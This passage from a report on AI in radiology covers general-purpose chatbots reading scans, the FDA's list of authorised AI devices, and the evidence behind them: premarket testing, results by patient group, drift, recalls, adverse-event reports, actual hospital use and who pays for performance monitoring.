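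Medical device law mainly restricts the companies that make and sell products, so a doctor who asks a chatbot about a difficult scan does not normally break it. The doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis and for keeping the patient's data private.

### Who uploads scans

Very little is known about how often people use general-purpose chatbots to read scans. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten trainees and practising radiologists before building RadLE and found that chatbot use was widespread. Trainees often consulted chatbots on their phones about difficult cases, where they might once have asked a colleague. Ten people from one research group's circle can't show how common this is in the profession. If it is common, the low scores on the first RadLE are worrying, because trainees were asking for help with the kind of case that the models got wrong.

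There is even less evidence on patients. Datta and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of patients who upload scans and sometimes favor the chatbot's answer over a doctor's. Asadi and colleagues write that more than 230 million people ask AI health questions every day, but OpenAI gave that as a weekly figure in January 2026. The figure covers all health questions, and nobody has published how many include a scan.

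In University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The cases described symptoms in text and included no images, but a patient who uploads a scan also wants to know what to do next, and advice to wait could do as much harm as a wrong reading.

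### Two forecasts

Some people expect general-purpose models to overtake specialised medical software, which would eventually leave hospitals with little reason to buy a separate product for each disease. Their best evidence is the pace of progress over the past year and the Korean results, where a new generation of the underlying model improved performance about four times as much as medical training did. General-purpose models may already have overtaken specialised tools that work with text. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised tools that answer doctors' questions. Critics object that the specialised tools are designed for looking up references, and that the general-purpose models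 may have been trained on the public test questions.

Others expect general-purpose models to reach clinics only inside products tested for a stated use. A hospital needs to know how often the software misses a bleed on its own kind of scan, whether next month's version will behave the same way, and who is responsible if it doesn't. A chatbot subscription provides none of this information. The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices supports this view, since it focuses on testing the finished device. Past predictions are another reason for caution. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a forecast he later had to withdraw.

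The two forecasts are compatible. Lingshu is a general-purpose model with medical training, and its maker could build the next version on a better base model. General-purpose models could therefore become the best at reading scans and still enter hospitals under another company's name, with a fixed list of findings and an FDA clearance. This seems the most likely outcome for hospitals in the next few years, because they already buy software that way and the law is designed for it. That would change if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google applied for authorisation itself. The company would then have to state a medical purpose, which it has so far had good commercial reasons to avoid.

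Patients can already upload their scans to a chatbot. Unless the FDA decides that the chatbot's maker intends this use, no law requires the company to show how often it reads scans correctly.

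## All authorised devices together: evidence, recalls and actual use

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Most of the products in the cases above are unusual because they look for disease in an image. By Harrison.ai's count, the triage, detection and diagnosis categories covered by its petition made up only about 15% of the list.

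Most of the other radiology entries improve, measure or manage images. Innolitics's list for the second quarter of 2026 includes software that removes noise from PET scans, a tool that outlines organs before radiotherapy, and several ultrasound machines. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 1,094 radiology devices authorised by the end of 2025. They could not match 465 of the devices to a single kind of scan, because these were general image-processing or image-management software. The total number of authorised devices is therefore a poor guide to how many can find a disease.

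### What the list counts

Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA authorised an average of two devices a year between 1995 and 2015, and 331 in 2025. According to Lee and Youn, radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–22 and fell to 77.5% over the next three years, as neurology and some other specialties grew faster.

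Several products above completed 510(k) review faster than the recent median of 170.5 days, including Aidoc's product with 11 findings (112 days) and Viz ICH (79 days).

Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a product appears again when an updated version needs a new clearance. In the second quarter of 2026, at least 12 of the 84 510(k) clearances were for changes to existing products. One of the 12 went to Lunit, which had changed the model and outputs of its mammography software. But a single entry can also cover many findings, as Aidoc's does.

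The list is also incomplete. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, or by their classification. A device whose summary lacks those terms may be missing, and one whose summary is not yet public is added in a later update. The update of 4 September 2026 included no decision later than 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs. The list gives each device's name, maker, date, submission number, review panel and product code, but not whether it is still on sale or whether any hospital uses it.

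The number of companies is uncertain. Lee and Youn count 576 manufacturers of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes another study, also covering 1,430 devices, that found 740 companies, perhaps because it treated subsidiaries or different spellings as separate companies. In that study, 68% of the companies had only one authorised device, so Aidoc, with more than 30 clearances, is far from typical.

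### What makers tested before sale

Several research groups have used the FDA's public summaries to study how makers tested their devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a median test size of 300 patients or samples among the summaries that gave a number. Viz LVO's test used 300 scans and Scaida's used 294, so both were close to this median. Only 127 of the 691 summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median among those was four.

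Two other reviews cover slightly later periods: *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the number of devices whose summaries reported each kind of test.

| Review | Devices | Prospective tests, including randomised | Randomised tests |
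|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 53 (8%) | 6 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | 33 (5%) | Not given |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 53 (6%) | 12 |

LumineticsCore's prospective trial with 900 patients was therefore exceptional, and so was Transpara's randomised trial, which took place after the product was on sale.

The reviews disagree about how many devices had any clinical test. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56% of devices across specialties, while Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical testing for 29% of radiology devices. The two groups must have defined a clinical test differently, because the difference in specialties can't explain the gap. Even if all 211 non-radiology devices in the first review had a study, 42% of its radiology devices would have had one. A figure for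 "clinically tested" devices is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

Sivakumar and colleagues also found that makers had tested only 56 of the 717 radiology devices (8%) with a person using them. Such testing matters more for software that marks suspicious areas, as the history of mammography CAD shows, than for software that only sorts or stores images.

All these figures are based on public information, and the FDA says that its summaries leave out most of what a maker may submit. In the review by Windecker and colleagues, 24% of the summaries said that there had been no clinical study, another 20% did not mention whether there had been one, and half of those that reported a study did not give its design. Some of these devices may have been tested better than the summaries suggest, but a hospital choosing between products cannot tell which.

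### How many devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

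These numbers are too low. The researchers took the trials' registration numbers from the devices' FDA pages, and a trial that starts after clearance would not normally appear there. They list no trials held in a single country outside the United States, so they can't have counted the Swedish trial of Transpara, although they cite its early results. Lin and colleagues, who searched for publications by product and company name, linked 39% of devices to at least one peer-reviewed paper. Most such papers measure accuracy, though, so a complete count of outcome trials would probably still be small.

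How much this matters depends on the device. Software that sharpens PET scans can be judged without a trial that measures deaths. The case for such a trial is much stronger when software is used to decide which mammograms get a second reader, or to send patients home without a doctor having looked at the image.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Makers would test their products on varied stored data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then run a trial measuring patient outcomes in at least 2,000 people. For many imaging products, 2,000 is too few. A trial with 1,000 stroke patients in each group could reliably detect a rise in the share living independently from 32% to about 38%, but an 11-minute time saving would probably produce a smaller rise. The Swedish screening trial only narrowly passed its test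 with almost 106,000 women. A fixed minimum would therefore produce many inconclusive trials, and makers would do better to calculate the trial size from the benefit they expect.

### Results by sex, age and ethnicity

A device can perform well on average but poorly in one group of patients, and few makers publish enough to rule this out. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study in the review by Windecker and colleagues, 29% had data by sex and 23% by age. Lin and colleagues found separate results by race or ethnicity for only 17 of 691 devices. They did find some check for differences between groups in 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 3% of earlier ones.

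*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024. Among their summaries, 43.5% gave the sex of the people in the test and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. But the number of women in a test doesn't show how well the software worked for them.

Published studies have the same gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Of these, 392 included patient numbers by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also included the software's results for those groups. Only eight studies included both for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely to include results by group, and company funding made no clear difference.

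Walston and colleagues also calculate how bad a hidden gap could be. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities in each group. In the worst case, every missed patient belongs to the same group. If that group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, its sensitivity is

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x.

Lunit's chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies, and 47% of the patients were women. The sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66% without changing the average. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are lower limits, not estimates, and the true gap may well be small. The largest possible gap is smaller when the average is very high. ChestLink missed ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays in Denmark, so its sensitivity in a group with 14% of the abnormal X-rays could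 not have been below about 93.5% in that sample.

Measuring the gap between groups takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs roughly 139 people with the disease in each group. If one person in ten has the disease, a comparison by sex needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets were too small for this comparison, even though it is one of the easiest to make because the two groups are usually similar in size.

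*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, an August 2026 review, reports that several imaging systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. These differences often cannot be checked for individual products. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that in Japan, none of the 20 approved products included results by age, sex or ethnicity in its official product information.

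### New hospitals and drift

Performance can also change with the hospital. Windecker and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients from changes in how the images are made, such as a new scanner or a software update on an old one. Either can happen when a product moves to a new hospital or at a hospital that has used it for years.

In the Japanese review, one lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on scans from GE machines and 69% on scans from Canon machines. Its average number of false marks per patient ranged from 1.3 to 2.0, depending on the manufacturer. Google's mammography system likewise needed a new threshold at working sites in England. Only three of the 20 products in the Japanese review came with any results by manufacturer, and none came with results by hospital, so a buyer usually can't look up the figure for its own scanners.

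Medical AI can perform far worse than expected, as a well-known case outside imaging shows. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent test of a model built into Epic's patient-record system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which many hospitals were already using, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

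Drift in an imaging product is hard to notice because the easiest number to track, how many scans the software flags, shows only some kinds of error. A hospital can count the flags without knowing which are right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software then flags 180 scans. If specificity falls to 80%, it flags 270, and the radiologists will soon complain. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, the software misses 20 diseased scans rather than 10, but the number of flags drops only to 170. This change is more dangerous but harder to notice, because a slightly healthier group of patients would lower the count just as much.

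When a maker finds drift, it may need to retrain the software, which a change control plan could cover. Such plans are still uncommon and show no sign of rapid growth. They accompanied 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) and 12 of the 86 authorised in the second quarter of 2026 (14%).

### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can mean a repair or software fix as well as removing a product from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices from the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

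The study also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference is probably because more than 40% of the devices were under three years old and had not had time for a late recall. The chance that a given device would be recalled in its first year was only 3.4%.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest investors may push public companies to launch too early. They also suggest requiring prospective tests or making clearances expire unless the maker confirms its results. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

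A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation. It compared software-only products with those that included hardware.

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
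| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Scanners have parts that break, and large public companies make many scanners. If scanner makers also tend to submit image-quality tests instead of clinical studies, hardware could account for much of the link between recalls and missing validation. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, specialty and clearance period, but not for hardware.

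Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware. Devices with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Devices whose summaries did not mention a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those whose summaries did (0.84 to 3.52). The researchers still describe this as an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher. The data are consistent with a large effect or none, so they neither establish nor rule out that better testing prevents recalls.

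Lin and colleagues summarise recalls with varied causes, including a faulty lock that stopped a scanner from working, grease that left marks on head images and a machine loud enough to damage hearing. Other faults bear more directly on diagnosis. One product's low sensitivity had delayed diagnoses, and another could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls Lin and colleagues found, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many products had problems.

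### Adverse-event reports

Makers must report certain malfunctions and injuries to an FDA database called MAUDE, and doctors and patients can report them too. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All were about 36 of the 691 devices. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.

So few reports could mean that the devices rarely hurt anyone, or that people rarely report the harm. The reports can't include all of the software's errors. In its own test, Scaida missed about 13% of bleeds. If 37 hospitals each saw 100 patients a year with bleeding in the head, software with that sensitivity would miss about 490 bleeds a year, as many as the total number of reports for all the devices. Most of those misses would harm nobody, because a radiologist reads every scan, and radiologists rarely report such errors.

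European data suggest that each reporting system misses problems that the other records. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries. Of the 903 devices, 36 had problems that appeared only in the American reports, 25 only in the European notices and 16 in both. Some of the difference must come from products sold in only one of the two markets. Among the recalled devices, the most common problem in these records was people using the device differently from how the maker expected, which tests on stored scans can't detect.

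### Authorised, bought and used

Authorisation lets a company sell a product, but hospitals have to buy it and run it, and radiologists have to look at the results, before it affects many patients. A hospital group that has bought one bleeding alert for one of its sites can truthfully say in a survey that it uses AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of hospitals have at least one imaging tool, run it on half of the scans it could process, and have radiologists who look at the result 80% of the time. AI then plays a part in 24% of eligible scans, although a survey would show 60% adoption. The share for any one product would be smaller.

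Insurance claims come closer to measuring actual use, but only for services with their own billing code. In the study of the retinal billing code, 3,440 patients had an AI eye test, an average of about 55 per healthcare organisation. This is compatible with the LumineticsCore maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics if most clinics test few patients. Claims are a poor measure of how much hospitals use triage alerts like those from Viz.ai and Aidoc, because hospitals generally don't bill for them separately.

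Heavy use does not prove benefit either. American radiologists adopted mammography CAD within a few years of Medicare raising payments for it, but CAD did not make them more accurate.

In England, about a third of acute trusts were using the national programme's chest imaging tools by June 2025, and a year later the software was processing about a third of all chest X-rays. Installation and use match more closely there, presumably because the software runs automatically once a hospital connects it. An American primary care clinic can own the retinal system and hardly use it, because it has to photograph each patient's eyes as an extra step.

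Even the number of images processed by the software probably overstates the AI's use, because that number doesn't show how often its findings changed a report.

### Monitoring and who pays for it

To check whether its software still works, a hospital has to compare the software's results with reliable diagnoses. The usual substitute is the radiologist's report, which is cheap and already exists. But the radiologist may have seen the software's result before writing the report, and an abnormality that both missed counts as agreement, as in the British tests of chest X-ray software. Language models can sort the reports quickly but add further errors.

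The other difficulty is the number of patients needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 196 patients with the disease from before the change and 196 from after it. A hospital that scans 1,000 people a year, 100 of whom have the disease, would need about two years of data from each period. Ten such hospitals sharing their data would need about ten weeks from each.

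This is the main argument for a shared registry like the American College of Radiology's. It could detect a faulty update that affected every site much sooner than any one hospital could. It would also show a hospital if its results were worse than elsewhere. But pooling doesn't help detect a problem at one hospital any sooner, such as a new scanner that the software handles badly. The other nine hospitals' results would dilute the effect, so each site still has to check its own figures.

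Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep "AI formularies", modelled on their lists of approved drugs. Hospitals would test each tool against local standards and then monitor its performance. A large teaching hospital could probably do this, but many of the trusts in the English programme were poorly equipped for it.

Hospitals currently bear much of the cost of monitoring. Their staff have to extract the data, review the disagreements and decide what to do about them, and Medicare's fixed payment for a hospital stay is the same whether or not they do this. The radiologists who wrote to the College about Harrison.ai's petition feared this kind of unpaid work. Makers could instead pay for monitoring and pass the cost on in the licence fee, which would spread it over all their customers. But makers have an interest in the results, so someone else would need to control the data.
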